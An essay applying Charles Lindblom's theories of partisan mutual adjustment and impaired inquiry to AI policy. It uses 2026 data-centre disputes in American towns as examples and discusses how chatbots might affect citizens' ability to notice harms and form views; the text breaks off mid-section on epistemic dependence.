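# Impaired Public Inquiry and the Democratic Correction of AI Policy

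## How policy is corrected without a central planner, and what citizens contribute

Partisan mutual adjustment is the American political scientist Charles Lindblom's term for coordination among groups that pursue their own aims and adapt to one another without a central coordinator. Lindblom, who taught at Yale University, developed the idea most fully in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). He used it to explain how a democracy both makes and repairs policy. When a measure harms a group, the group objects, and officials or companies change course once ignoring the objection becomes harder than addressing it. Self-correction, in this sense, is how people notice, contest and reduce the harm from a policy through pressure from affected groups.

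No central planner directs artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, companies, state legislatures, federal agencies and courts each settle some part of how people build and use it, and ordinary citizens affect the outcome mostly by putting pressure on one of these. Their success depends on their ability to find out what is going wrong and decide what they want done about it. Lindblom came to think that elites, schools, media and business had weakened this ability, a condition he called impairment. AI now affects it too, because many people use AI to get information and think problems through, and because AI can persuade people.

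### Coordination without a coordinator

The central claim of the 1965 book, according to the student summary Wikisum's *Lindblom*, is that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose, or rules that fully prescribe how they deal with one another. Lindblom liked to illustrate this with a busy sidewalk, where people walking fast towards each other pass without injury even though nobody tells them where to step. *Two Different Ways of Doing Something* (Kolderie, 1983) records this example from a talk he gave in Minnesota. His largest example was the market, which feeds and fuels much of the world with no one in charge of the whole.

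In this theory, a partisan is anyone who acts on their own values, whether or not they belong to a political party. Partisans need not share a goal or even recognise a common problem. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, a conference paper that preceded the book, counted presidents, legislators, committees, agencies and countless private groups as partisans, and described three ways in which they adjust. Most groups use all three at once. In the atomistic way, a group decides without regard to the effects on others, who then adapt. In the deferential way, a group avoids whatever would hurt or provoke another group and looks for what it can still achieve. In the strategic way, a group uses argument, threats, promises or direct pressure, often through an alliance with someone who has power it lacks.

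### Small steps and the harms they leave out

Lindblom argued against the standard advice that governments should state their objectives, survey all the options and choose the best. He thought nobody could follow it. The federal budget of the time ran to 2,000 pages and some $70 billion, and no person or committee could make the thousands of comparisons that a full survey would require. Dividing the work helps only partly, because each division develops its own aims and subordinates send misleading reports to their superiors. A planner also cannot take the objectives from voters, because a candidate's victory does not reveal what the winning side wanted on any particular issue, and election campaigns never address most of the choices a government makes.

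Lindblom called what officials do in practice the incremental method, or policy by small steps. Officials compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, study only the points on which those options differ, leave out some things that matter, and expect to come back to the subject later. They also discover what they value as they choose, much as a car buyer may not know they care about looks until they compare two models.

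Lindblom's defence of that last habit, which sounds like a defect, is the core of the theory, and he made it with an imaginary highway programme. A president and his advisers want more roads for the sake of defence, traffic and economic development. They ignore the effects on road deaths, toll-road owners, church attendance, and the homes and parks in the way. When the plan reaches Congress, the states and the toll-road authorities defend some of the interests the planners neglected. Other groups wait and lobby the officials who carry out the programme. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to counter it. No single participant has considered everything, but others have defended much of what each one overlooked.

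In his better-known 1959 essay on "muddling through," Lindblom compared such groups to watchdogs. They get damage repaired after another body has caused it, and they head off damage they see coming. A planner would have to imagine all these harms in advance, whereas the people who live with a harm need only notice it. They also have a motive to report it accurately. In the Minnesota talk, as Kolderie recorded it, Lindblom said that people inside a hierarchy gain from distorting what they pass along, while people who must adjust to one another need good information.

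The two ideas support each other. Small steps are tolerable because other groups address what each step left out, which is easier when the step is small enough to modify.

Lindblom put much of this forward as hypotheses, and the objections are serious. *Efficient self-coordination in policy networks*, a simulation study, finds the claims about general welfare in *The Intelligence of Democracy* implausible for any one of his mechanisms taken alone, because either the mechanism brings no significant gain in the general case or the burden of negotiation rises steeply. The study does accept his point that real politics often combines several mechanisms. *Assessing incrementalism* re-examines five of the theory's assumptions, including that governments can remedy and reverse the small steps they take. That last assumption seems safer for a tax rate than for a highway, which is hard to undo once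 built.

Lindblom himself later made the most damaging objection. In the 1960s he wrote as though no group had an extraordinary bargaining advantage, or as though a counterforce would generally form against any group that did. *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, in which Blokland introduces and reprints an interview from 2000, describes how Lindblom abandoned this view from the late 1970s. Corporations have far more money, knowledge and organisation than other interests, and governments listen to them readily because a government that presides over high unemployment tends to fall. Mutual adjustment still happens under those conditions, but the groups with the least bargaining power do most of the adjusting.

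### The chain of self-correction

The steps behind the highway example, and behind most cases like it, run in a rough order:

1. Someone notices a harm, or sees one coming.
2. They form a view of its cause.
3. They form a volition, which is Lindblom's word for a considered want or choice that a person forms by inquiring, as opposed to a fixed preference.
4. They find allies.
5. Together they press officials or firms, through argument, votes, lawsuits or protest.
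6. The officials or firms adjust, and other groups then adjust to them.

The first three links require citizens who can probe, Lindblom's term for the continuing, inconclusive questioning by which people work out what is wrong and what they want. The fourth also requires some probing, because people looking for allies have to see where their complaint overlaps with somebody else's. Lindblom thought in 1961 that the search for allies was useful in itself, since it pushed group leaders to define their group's interest in a form that others could share. The fifth and sixth depend more on votes, money, lawyers and access.

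Failures early in the chain are harder to see than failures late in it. A protest that a council ignores is still on record, but a harm that nobody notices, or that everybody blames on the wrong cause, leaves no such record. At the third link, if elites shape the wants that citizens then press on them, which Lindblom called circularity, the remaining links can all work smoothly without correcting the policy.

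How much probing the chain requires is an open question. Lindblom's churchmen could respond to empty pews without tracing them back to the highway programme, so a partial understanding of the cause may be enough. Nor did he think that everyone had to take part. In the interview with Blokland, he recalled telling economics students that about 5 percent of shoppers, the ones who watch prices closely, keep the pressure on grocers for everybody. He said a similarly small group of active citizens might do the same for democracy, though he allowed that this could be far too optimistic. The comparison is imperfect because a grocer charges careless and careful shoppers the same low price, while an active minority in politics can win things for itself alone. Still, if Lindblom was even roughly right, a decline in inquiry among the few who act would matter more than the same decline among people who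 would not have taken part anyway.

### A data-centre dispute in Yorkville

Data centres, which house the servers that run AI systems, set off disputes in a number of American towns in 2026. One of the better documented was in Yorkville, Illinois, where the city initially considered around a dozen proposals covering about 3,000 acres. According to Shaw Local's *Data center developer drops proposal after losing Yorkville City Council support* (2026), the city had already approved three large projects, of 1,034, 540 and 228 acres, almost unanimously. The dispute came to a head over a much smaller proposal from Yorkville Nexus V and Green Door Capital to build on 80 acres near a housing subdivision called Caledonia.

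The city's planning and zoning committee voted unanimously against the plan. The developers proposed a smaller version, set further from the houses. Meanwhile, residents spoke against data centres at several consecutive meetings, sometimes late into the night, then held a public protest and hired an attorney to fight further approvals. Jed Davis, the area's Republican state representative, said his own polling showed residents overwhelmingly opposed, and he came out against future data centres as proposed. Over several days of talks with the city, the developers learned that they lacked the council's support and withdrew. Mayor John Purcell announced this to applause at the April 14 council meeting and said there was "no more appetite" for projects beyond those already approved.

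Several partisans adjusted here, to different people. The developers adjusted twice, first to the planning committee by shrinking and moving the project, then to the council by dropping it. Davis adjusted to the voters he had polled. The council had approved 1,802 acres with hardly a dissenting vote, but it turned against the next 80 under sustained opposition from residents. Purcell expected other developers, some of whom already had rezoned land, to take the hint. In Lindblom's terms, the protest and the use of an attorney were strategic adjustment, and the developers' retreat was closer to deferential adjustment.

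The residents' influence on the outcome is less certain than the applause suggests. Purcell gave "several different reasons" for the loss of support and said only that closeness to the subdivision was probably one of them. He also said the city had been discussing the three earlier projects for about two years, while others came in late. If the council felt it had enough data centres, it might have stopped near this point with less prompting. The correction was also partial, since the approved projects cover more than twenty times the area of the one residents helped to defeat.

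Disputes in other towns involved different links in the chain. In Brighton, Colorado, residents learned of a planned campus of eight data centres only through open-records requests, which turned up documents on two meetings in 2025 between city officials and a planning firm. Denver7's *Plans for data center campus in Brighton halted* describes how hundreds of people later filled the council meeting. Without the requests, residents would have found out later, perhaps too late. People can also be harmed by a project and have no vote in the town that decides on it. In Hoffman Estates, Illinois, a developer withdrew its request to rezone 186 acres after a backlash. *Developer withdraws rezoning request for controversial data center in Hoffman Estates* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that the backlash raised questions across the state about what say neighbouring communities should have.

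In Gardner, Kansas, a data centre proposal failed over money. More than 100 residents attended a council meeting on the plan by Beale Infrastructure, but city officials told Mellott (2026), in *Gardner data center plan withdrawn by company after resident opposition*, that the company withdrew after learning it would get no public incentives. In Fayetteville, Georgia, a developer dropped its appeal against a planning commission's refusal one day before the hearing. A councilman said that if a town hall meeting had influenced the company, the credit belonged to "the power of the people". The Citizen's *Data Center Appeal Withdrawn in Fayetteville, the “Power of the People”* (2026) also reports that the city had by then imposed a moratorium and changed its development code to rule out data centres, which would have given the company enough reason to withdraw.

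Every one of these cases ended in a withdrawal, which is partly why they made the news. A project that no neighbour heard about in time produces no such story. The cases therefore show that the chain can work, but not how often it does. Siting is also an easy test, because the building has an address, the neighbours know they are affected, and one elected council takes the vote. Someone rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved, let alone find the others it rejected for the same reason.

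### The partisans in AI policy

The parties that adjust to one another over AI rules are more numerous and further apart. Developers adjust to legislatures, either by changing a product to meet a law or by lobbying to change the law. Legislatures adjust to voters and developers, and American state legislatures also adjust to federal efforts to limit state AI laws. Agencies write rules in response to statutes and complaints, and revise them when somebody sues. Courts act only on the cases people bring, but developers adjust to their judgments, and so do insurers, who can raise premiums or refuse to cover a risk. Workers bargain with employers over which tasks a machine may take on. Voters respond to what they hear about all this, and some of those trying to influence them spend heavily on elections.

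Part of what voters hear now reaches them through AI. A large language model is a computer program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to write, summarise and answer questions. Today's leading chatbots, programs that people converse with in ordinary language, run on these models. Someone in Yorkville could have asked a chatbot to explain a long zoning application the night before a meeting and arrived better prepared than residents were ten years ago. The same person could also have trusted the chatbot's account of the project's water use without asking anyone else.

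The question is whether AI, as a source of information, a persuader and an aid to thinking, weakens citizens' ability to probe further than Lindblom thought other influences already had, and so weakens the public's part in deciding how to govern AI. Experiments can measure how far a conversation with a chatbot shifts an opinion, and whether people who rely on one for an answer understand the subject less well afterwards. They are good at establishing cause but provide weaker evidence about everyday life. Audits of chatbots' answers, usage records and surveys come closer to everyday life because they cover what people ask, what answers they get and how far they trust them. Opinion polls and case records of disputes over AI rules bear most directly on whether policy corrects itself, but AI is only one of many influences there, and its effect is hard to isolate. Trials of possible remedies test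 whether anyone can protect or improve public inquiry in practice. None of this evidence measures probing directly, so how much it proves depends on what Lindblom meant by impairment and whether he was right about it.

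## Lindblom's theory of impaired inquiry and its critics

*Inquiry and Change* (Lindblom, 1990), published three decades after Lindblom's essay on muddling through, is his fullest account of impairment. He examined how citizens, officials, opinion leaders and social scientists try to solve social problems, and he saw a tragic gap between the difficulty of the problems and people's ability to solve them. Some of the gap is natural, because the human mind can calculate and remember only so much. Lindblom cared more about the part that society produces, because society might be able to reduce it.

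### How people come to want things

Lindblom thought that people seldom come to social problems with their preferences already formed, whereas economists usually treat a preference as something a person already has and reveals through a purchase or a vote. A resident whose town is considering a data centre has no ready opinion on how much noise to accept for a given amount of tax revenue. She has to form one by finding out what the building would do, talking to neighbours, imagining life beside it and noticing which losses trouble her. She probes aims as well as facts, and later experience can unsettle the volition she arrives at.

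A volition can therefore be no better than the inquiry that produced it. If people form their preferences, anyone who influences how they do so also influences the result of an election, even a perfectly fair one. A democracy would only need to count preferences accurately if they were fixed.

Lindblom found damaging influences at every stage of life. He argued that parents teach children not to think certain thoughts, that schools often indoctrinate more than they educate, and that politicians and advertisers then misrepresent the world to adults. American schools, he told Blokland in 2000, urge pupils to vote and then teach them that any further involvement in politics is a dirty business. *Lindblom's lament* (Atkinson 2011, *Policy and Society*) lists three more causes from the book: concentrated media, state monopolies over information, and social inequality. Secrecy keeps facts from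 people who would have used them, whereas upbringing can stop a question from occurring to anyone.

Some influence helps inquiry, since people learn to probe from other people and hardly anyone could form a view of a tax law alone. In the interview Lindblom drew the line roughly between communication that informs and communication intended to control. He complained that messages from business and politicians overlap too much to offer real alternatives, are made with little regard for the truth, and drown out everybody else. The line is hard to apply to a single message, because a campaigner who wants to win may also be telling the truth. It is easier to apply to all the messages that reach a person, because one can check whether they include competing accounts.

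Lindblom thought that elites' inquiry is impaired too. He described history as a long struggle between elites who want to keep their power and masses who want to limit it. Violence uses up resources and works badly in the long run, so elites come to rely on teaching respect for hierarchy, obedience, trust and the value of inequality. He saw no conspiracy in this. Elites hear the same messages as everyone else and eventually believe them.

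Lindblom thought his own profession was impaired too, and gave it a chapter called *Professional Impairment*. He argued that social scientists take many of their assumptions from popular thought and so share its blind spots. They also have a narrow idea of scientific method, which makes them keener to prove things than to probe. Blokland, who is sympathetic to Lindblom, gives an example in a later essay, *Politics is no Match for Business*. Research on inequality and power largely disappeared from the academic agenda in the 1980s, although nobody had settled the questions, and returned only after 2000, when the inequalities had become very large.

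### Experts and the competition of ideas

If everyone's inquiry is impaired, no group can do the thinking for the rest. Lindblom contrasted a scientific society with a self-guiding one. In the scientific society, experts study a problem, agree on the correct solution and get the government to adopt it. In the self-guiding society, citizens and officials work out what they want as well as how to get it, and experts help them.

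Lindblom preferred the self-guiding society because solving a social problem is largely a matter of choosing ends. An engineer can measure a data centre's noise at the nearest bedroom window, but experts depend on the people who sleep there to judge how much noise is too much. Lindblom therefore put his hopes in a competition of ideas and rejected agreement, whether among scientists or the public, as the route to better solutions. He proposed to judge a society's competence by its discord over ends and values.

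Lindblom's theory of impaired inquiry extends his earlier theory of mutual adjustment from how groups interact to how people think. Rival groups can bargain hard while sharing an assumption that none of them has examined, and bargaining will not expose it.

### The privileged position of business

Lindblom reached this view through a narrower argument about corporations in *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he broke with his views of the 1960s. As Blokland reconstructs it, the argument starts from the decisions that executives make with little direction from the market: where to build, which technology to use, how to organise work and what to pay themselves. Consumers can refuse to buy a product, but they cannot initiate one and have no say in where the factory goes.

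These decisions determine jobs, prices and growth, which governments depend on for re-election. A government in a market economy cannot order a company to invest, so it can only offer inducements, such as tax breaks, roads, research money and favourable laws. Lindblom called the standing this gives companies the privileged position of business. He stressed that no one has to bribe, deceive or pressure officials into granting it, because anyone who understands the job of governing will see why it is needed.

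Blokland's modern example of business privilege is the Tesla car factory near Berlin, which opened in March 2022. The state of Brandenburg had to change zoning plans, clear 300 hectares of forest and move a railway station two kilometres to accommodate it. The state's premier and economy minister spent a relaxed evening with Tesla's head, Elon Musk, going over the remaining tasks. Residents and environmental groups had hearings and appeals, but no such meeting. At the start of 2022, Tesla was still waiting for its final permit, months after it had planned to begin production. Lindblom used "privilege" to mean a large advantage, and he accepted that companies do not always get their way.

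Companies have further advantages when they enter politics openly. They can spend corporate funds on lobbying, campaigns and teaching materials. They already have an organisation and a professional staff, whereas citizens must build a group in their spare time. They also know the officials, who may not notice when a conversation about investment turns into one about legislation.

### Circularity and the grand issues

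Lindblom thought that a government that must please both companies and voters faced less conflict between them than one would expect. Voters rarely demanded the redistribution of income, the control of monopolies or a say in how companies are run. His possible explanation, which he called circularity, was that business had already helped to shape what voters asked for.

Lindblom confined the claim mainly to what he called grand issues, which include private enterprise, the autonomy of corporations, the distribution of income and wealth, and the closeness of business and government. In a passage that Atkinson quotes from the 1977 book, he says that corporate influence on these issues usually confirms what people want and seldom changes it. People mostly get the message from news stories, films, speeches and conversations that don't carry a company's name. They grow up with the existing institutions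 and judge new proposals by them, though they could judge the institutions too. Those who hope to rise socially have an added reason to adopt the beliefs of the class they want to join.

The emphasis on confirmation makes the theory harder to test, because an influence that keeps opinions as they are produces no change to measure. An experiment that counts changed minds can detect persuasion, but it will miss a message that keeps people from considering a change.

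The response to *Politics and Markets* was a small example of how the competition of ideas was lopsided, though a book attacking corporate power could still succeed. In February 1978, the oil company Mobil took out a large advertisement in *The New York Times* that called it worrying that a Yale professor held such views. Lindblom asked the newspaper for space to reply and learned that he, too, would have to buy an advertisement, which he could not afford. Exxon, which had been discussing funds for environmental research with the institute he directed, broke off contact. Both accounts rest partly on what Lindblom told Blokland in 1998. However, the American Political Science Association gave the book an award, and reviewers who disagreed with its politics praised it.

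Lindblom's confidence in circularity grew faster than the evidence he offered for it. In 1977 he presented it as a possibility that needed serious investigation. By 2000 he told Blokland that elites largely shape people's preferences and that this had completely corrupted the idea of popular control.

### Agreement as a symptom

Lindblom's main evidence was that citizens agreed on the grand issues, which he called convergence. He called it extraordinary that "masses of voters vote very much like their elites" and ask so little for themselves. He reasoned that people with different incomes, jobs and experiences should reach different conclusions about who ought to hold wealth and power. He also noted that opinions about sex, marriage, manners and dress had changed enormously over the same period. People could therefore abandon what their parents taught them, but they did so least on the issues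 where business had the most to lose.

Another possible explanation for the contrast is that opinion moves slowly on economic questions because people can't experiment privately with the alternatives. A couple can live together unmarried and see how it goes, at little risk to anyone else, but they can't try out a different system of corporate ownership on their own.

People may also agree because something is true. Agreement is evidence of impairment only to the extent that it would be less likely if people were inquiring freely. Nearly everyone would accept that lead is poisonous whether or not inquiry was impaired, so their agreement isn't evidence of impairment. But the evidence on whether owners or employees should choose a company's managers is mixed and interests conflict, so people who thought the question through separately would probably reach different conclusions. If almost everyone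 agrees, a shared influence becomes a more likely explanation. The number of people who agree then adds little support to the belief, because people who took it from one source provide little more evidence than that source alone.

Lindblom's own views show how hard it is to tell whether agreement results from impairment. He cited voters' lack of interest in central planning as part of the convergence that needed explaining. Yet he had argued for decades that central planners lack the knowledge to run an economy, and he did not attribute that conclusion to impairment. Voters who agreed with him might have reached it the same way he did.

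Lindblom's best answer is that people converge on a bundle of beliefs without having considered its parts. He separated markets from private enterprise, for example, a step that the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who was not a political ally, called a milestone. In one arrangement that Lindblom described, the government buys finished goods from competing firms, as it already buys roads and space rockets, and then sells or rations them to consumers. Prices still coordinate production, but officials steer it through their purchases. Lindblom offered this as an option for particular sectors and did not campaign for it. Few voters have heard of it, so few can have considered and rejected it. Agreement deserves more respect when the people who agree can describe the alternatives.

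*Deep Agreements* (Baumtrog, 2024) is a philosophical account of agreements so deep that disagreement cannot overcome them. An agreement's depth does not show whether it came from thorough testing or effective teaching, since beliefs formed either way can resist challenge.

Disagreement is an equally unreliable sign of healthy inquiry. *Assessing incrementalism* argues that globalisation and the "culture wars" have made it untenable to assume a strong consensus on values. By Lindblom's index, that should indicate a more competent society, but people can quarrel bitterly over ends without examining them. Lindblom could reply that the culture wars mostly leave wealth and corporate power unchallenged, which is partly fair. But if no loud disagreement ever counts as being about a grand issue, his claim that people converge on those issues becomes true by definition.

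### The missing standard and the charge of contempt

We may be able to call a person's thinking impaired by comparison, without knowing how they would think otherwise. This would answer an objection to Lindblom, who believed that nobody escapes impairment and so could hardly claim to know what unimpaired thinking would be like. A doctor can tell that smoke has damaged a patient's lungs without knowing how fast the patient would have run with perfect ones. Similarly, a government that hides accident records makes inquiry into accidents worse, whatever people would have concluded from the records. Lindblom's own judgments were relative in this way. He thought that the situation was better in 2000 than in 1850, and better in 1850 than in 1750. The defence works well for secrecy and censorship, but less well for upbringing and advertising, where calling the influence one-sided requires some idea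 of what a balanced one would contain.

Critics can also compare the theory to false consciousness, the Marxist idea that workers misunderstand their own interests because they have absorbed the beliefs of the ruling class. Both theories explain why people who would gain from equality do not ask for it. But Marxist parties often claimed to know the workers' real interests and to act on them. Lindblom gave nobody that authority, because he believed that leaders and scholars were impaired too. He did not say what people would want if they probed freely, and his remedy was to let them hear and argue more.

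Lindblom's theory can still carry some contempt for citizens. In an interview with Blokland, he spoke of "the incompetence of the impaired people and their impaired leaders" and said that a convention to rewrite the American constitution would be a catastrophe because of who would attend. Publishers Weekly, the book trade magazine, read *Inquiry and Change* as a devastating critique of "massive social apathy", a phrase that blames citizens. Blokland raised a harder case. The sociologist Alan Wolfe had talked at length with middle-class Americans in the suburbs and found them fairly open-minded about race, gender and immigration but uninterested in politics beyond their own surroundings. Lindblom granted that biology partly limits how far people's interest extends, but he attributed the total lack of interest to impairment. Some of these suburbanites may just have preferred their families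 and gardens. If the theory treats every such preference as damage, it cannot account for people who have their own reasons for avoiding politics.

### A theory that is hard to refute

British trade unions show how hard it is to find evidence that would count against Lindblom's theory. Cedric Sandford, who reviewed *Politics and Markets* in 1979, objected that British unions seemed to control output and employment as much as business did. Wolfe made a similar point about countries with well-organised workers. Lindblom had anticipated this objection, conceding that British unions were unusually strong but noting that some people blamed them for the country's long stagnation. If they were right, the British case only showed that a market economy needs business to dominate. After 1979, union membership fell from 13 million to about 7.3 million in 2000, and Blokland counts this decline as confirmation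 of Lindblom's theory too.

On this reading, both strong and weak unions support the theory. Wildavsky likened Lindblom's account to Catch-22, because business harms democracy when it gets its way and the economy when it does not. The claim about investment can still be tested by comparing what happens to jobs and investment when governments resist business demands. The claim about circularity is harder to test. If citizens support companies, their support is explained by elite influence, and if they oppose them, a defender can say that the influence was incomplete. The claim becomes testable only if someone specifies beforehand which opinions should change, and in which direction, when a particular influence grows or disappears.

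### Attachment to the status quo

Atkinson agrees with *Inquiry and Change* that public inquiry is impaired but doubts its explanation of why. Lindblom had compared enlightenment to a train that makes every stop and reaches each one late. Atkinson thinks Lindblom struggled to explain the delay and fell back on "the usual suspects", such as media concentration and indoctrination. In Atkinson's view, Lindblom overlooked the hold that existing arrangements have on people and institutions.

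Existing policies persist partly because of constitutions. The political scientist George Tsebelis counts veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a change requires. The more of them there are, and the further apart their aims, the fewer alternatives to the present policy they will all accept. The United States has many, including two legislative chambers, a president and the states. A parliamentary system with a majority government may have only one, and can change policy quickly. With many veto players, a reform can fail even when citizens have inquired well and know what they want.

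The other part is psychological and does not depend on corporate messages. People generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Most will refuse to stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stand to win at least $30. They also judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction. Many parents would rather leave a child unvaccinated against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 than accept a vaccine that kills fewer than 5. Accountability can make this worse. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants who had to answer for their decision resisted approving a drug with possibly lethal side effects even when its benefits outweighed its harms.

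Atkinson's explanation is simpler than Lindblom's and has stronger experimental support, but most of the experiments test how people choose between options they are given. They do more to explain why officials hesitate to adopt a proposal than why nobody makes one. Atkinson also accepts that inequality helps the status quo persist, so his account adds to Lindblom's more than it replaces it.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about whose arrangements will last. If attachment to the familiar were the only cause, arrangements that favour workers would last as long as those that favour companies. The decline of British unions after 1979 seems to support Lindblom on this point. But Britain also has the kind of parliamentary system in which veto theory predicts rapid change, so the case does not show which account is right.

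### Remedies and the attentive minority

Lindblom's boldest remedy was to keep companies from shaping opinion. In the interview with Blokland, he defended banning corporations from making political donations, giving research grants and spreading political views. He argued that a corporation can do its work without a voice in elections, science, education or the arts, just as it can without a vote. He saw no reason to think markets would collapse even if companies could not advertise their products.

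Such a ban would be hard to draft. Newspapers and publishers are companies too, so the law would have to distinguish Mobil from the newspaper that printed its advertisement. The ban also wouldn't cover rich individuals. Musk, for example, had 74 million Twitter followers by the end of 2021, according to Blokland, and could reach a large audience without advertising. In the United States the ban would conflict with *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Supreme Court ruled that government may not restrict corporations' independent political spending. It is also questionable in principle to silence some speakers in order to widen a competition of ideas. Lindblom answered that those speakers offered few real alternatives and kept the rest from being heard.

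The remedy for impaired inquiry depends on the process it is meant to repair, since impaired citizens and leaders would have to want it. Lindblom knew this, called himself deeply pessimistic and thought that progress might be visible only over periods of a hundred years. He favoured cautious steps that people could test. Atkinson adds that Lindblom did not even rule out that impairment has advantages.

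This makes Lindblom's remark about an attentive minority more important, because it means that fewer people have to inquire well. But he offered his figure of 5 percent, for shoppers who watch prices, as an analogy and had no data for politics. The shopper's task is also easier. She compares two prices, while an active citizen has to work out what is wrong and what to want, and impairment weakens people's ability to do both. A minority with the same blind spots as everyone else would therefore press hard for the wrong things.

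The attentive minority would also need to share the interests of the rest of the public, or at least understand them. Blokland cites research by Jeffrey Berry and Theda Skocpol which found that American interest groups increasingly represent educated and well-paid people, and that they hire lobbyists where members once took part themselves. Such groups may attend mostly to their own interests. A small minority is also easier to mislead than a whole nation. Population averages could then stay steady while inquiry among the active minority got much better or much worse.

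### Signs of impairment

Nobody can observe impairment directly, but the theory and the objections to it suggest where to look.

| What to examine | Would suggest impairment | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | People know only the options that officials and companies discuss | People can describe other options and explain why they reject them |
| Who agrees with whom | Those who gain from an arrangement and those who lose by it defend it in the same stock phrases | Views vary with interests and experience |
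| What moves opinion | Opinion follows the volume of messages | Opinion follows events and evidence, even against the prevailing message |
| Balanced information and discussion | Views spread out or change greatly | Views hold, and people can answer the other side |
| Timing | People notice a harm long after the evidence was available to them | People notice early and seek a remedy |
| Loss of an influence | The range of opinion widens when a suspected influence disappears | The range stays the same |

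Some of these signs are ambiguous. Opinions may change after a briefing because the briefing was slanted, and a late complaint may reflect a harm that took years to appear. Comparing places or periods with and without a suspected influence would be more convincing, provided little else differed. People's knowledge of alternatives is the best guide to whether their agreement came from inquiry, because it depends on how they reached their view and not on whether the view is popular.

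AI policy is a better test between Lindblom and Atkinson than older grand issues are, because the rules are still new and people have had less time to grow attached to them. If citizens still settled early on opinions that suit AI companies, and could not describe any others, that would support Lindblom's explanation. His explanation would be weaker if opinions varied widely, or turned against the companies despite heavy spending on persuasion.

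## Theoretical arguments that AI weakens or strengthens public inquiry

AI could impair probing in three ways. It may select and word the information people receive, supply arguments for one side, or do thinking that people would otherwise do themselves. These affect different steps in self-correction and depend on different conditions, so evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The main theorists of these risks do not base their arguments on Lindblom's theory, so any connection between their work and his chain of self-correction is an inference. Wihbey's *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (2024) starts from the old idea that a democracy needs informed citizens, and Coeckelbergh's *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022) starts from people's control over their own beliefs. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han start from the American philosopher John Dewey.

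### Selecting and wording what people learn

AI-mediated information is news and facts that reach people in text an AI system has selected, summarised or written. If the text leaves out a harm or attributes it to the wrong cause, people may fail at the first two links of the chain: noticing that something is wrong and forming a view of why.

Wihbey thinks AI models unavoidably leave some things out. Developers train them on what people have already written, while democratic politics depends partly on things people have yet to say. He calls this mismatch epistemic anachronism. People know a great deal that they cannot put into words. They also hide unpopular opinions until they see others voice them, and they judge whether a rule is fair partly by emotion and imagination. In Lindblom's highway example, the churchmen's complaint about Sunday driving was once unspoken, and a model trained a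 year before they voiced it would have contained nothing about it.

The omissions could also reinforce themselves. Wihbey imagines a region that has lost its newspapers, where entrepreneurs launch a news service run almost entirely by AI. It gathers public records of meetings, crime and weather, and emails residents for comment. Its coverage is reliable and includes groups that the press used to neglect. But residents begin to act on what they read. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *AI and Epistemic Risk*, Wihbey gave the example of people who turn up at a school board meeting, approving or angry, because of a story the system produced, and the system then covers the meeting. Eventually it becomes hard to find any local opinion that the coverage did not help to form, a condition Wihbey calls epistemic capture or lock-in. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, calls it "epistemic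 incest" and points out that the information could all be true and still lose touch with current politics.

Web search weakens part of this argument, because a chatbot that searches the web can find a complaint posted this morning. It cannot find a complaint that nobody has written down, which people hear about from a neighbour or a persistent local reporter. AI would therefore make problems harder to notice mainly if people stopped using those channels or the channels lost their funding. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) warns of something like the second, arguing that economic trends in media and technology threaten already weak sources of trustworthy information. This effect would also be limited to harms that people cannot perceive directly. A resident kept awake by cooling fans does not need a chatbot to notice the noise, but a job applicant might need one to discover that a hiring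 program rejected them.

Wihbey wants to protect "organic cognition," his term for thought that machines have not substantially shaped. This standard is doubtful if Lindblom was right that parents, schools and advertisers shape people's thinking, since they did so long before AI. It is fairer to compare AI with the sources people would otherwise use. Wihbey does this himself when he concedes that, in his imagined region, some low-cost news might be better than none.

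### Supplying arguments for one side

A campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue for its position, and a chatbot can also favour a position without being instructed to. Either would threaten the third link, where people form a volition. Coeckelbergh argues that the danger is greater than with a search engine or a badly informed friend, because developers build large language models to produce convincing text, whether or not it is true. That is somewhat overstated, and he himself says that developers generally want true output and try to prevent false statements.

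Persuasion does not by itself impair inquiry. A citizen who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has probed successfully. Persuasion would break the third link only if it favoured one side overall, reached people outside experiments, had effects that lasted until people voted or acted, and worked by some means other than giving people good reasons. The last condition is the hardest to test, because a measured shift in opinion does not show whether people now understand the issue better or worse.

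A chatbot that tells users what they already believe would not shift their views, but it would fit Lindblom's account of corporate influence better than one that changes their minds.

### Thinking on people's behalf

Philosophers use the term epistemic agency for the control a person has over forming and revising beliefs. Coeckelbergh argues that AI can weaken it without forcing or deceiving anyone. He adapts a thought experiment about Claire, who grew up among white supremacists and later learns that science does not support what they taught her. She is free to drop the belief. But suppose a search tool then gives her an accurate statistic showing that white people tend to be more successful in her society. The statistic doesn't explain the cause, but she gets it so easily that she has less reason to look for one, which makes her belief harder to revise.

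Claire fails at the second link in Lindblom's chain because she has a fact but no explanation. Delegating other kinds of thinking would affect the third and fourth links. The information scientist Elise Silva told Hendrix that her biggest concern was people losing the ability to analyse a variety of sources and relate them to one another, a skill she said takes a long time to learn. Citizens use the same skill to weigh what they want and to work out where their complaints overlap with other people's.

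AI's effect on public inquiry depends largely on what people do with the time it saves them. A resident who has a chatbot summarise a zoning application might spend the evening discussing it with neighbours, and end up questioning it more than if she had read the full document. AI would weaken public inquiry if people accepted its answers without inquiring further, their own reasoning then got worse for lack of practice, and nobody else in their group made up for it.

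### When dependence does harm

Epistemic dependence means relying on another person or system for beliefs that one cannot or does not check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it is often rational. He claims that if someone has good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons for a belief, then she has good reasons to hold it too, even if she lacks the other person's evidence or could not understand it.

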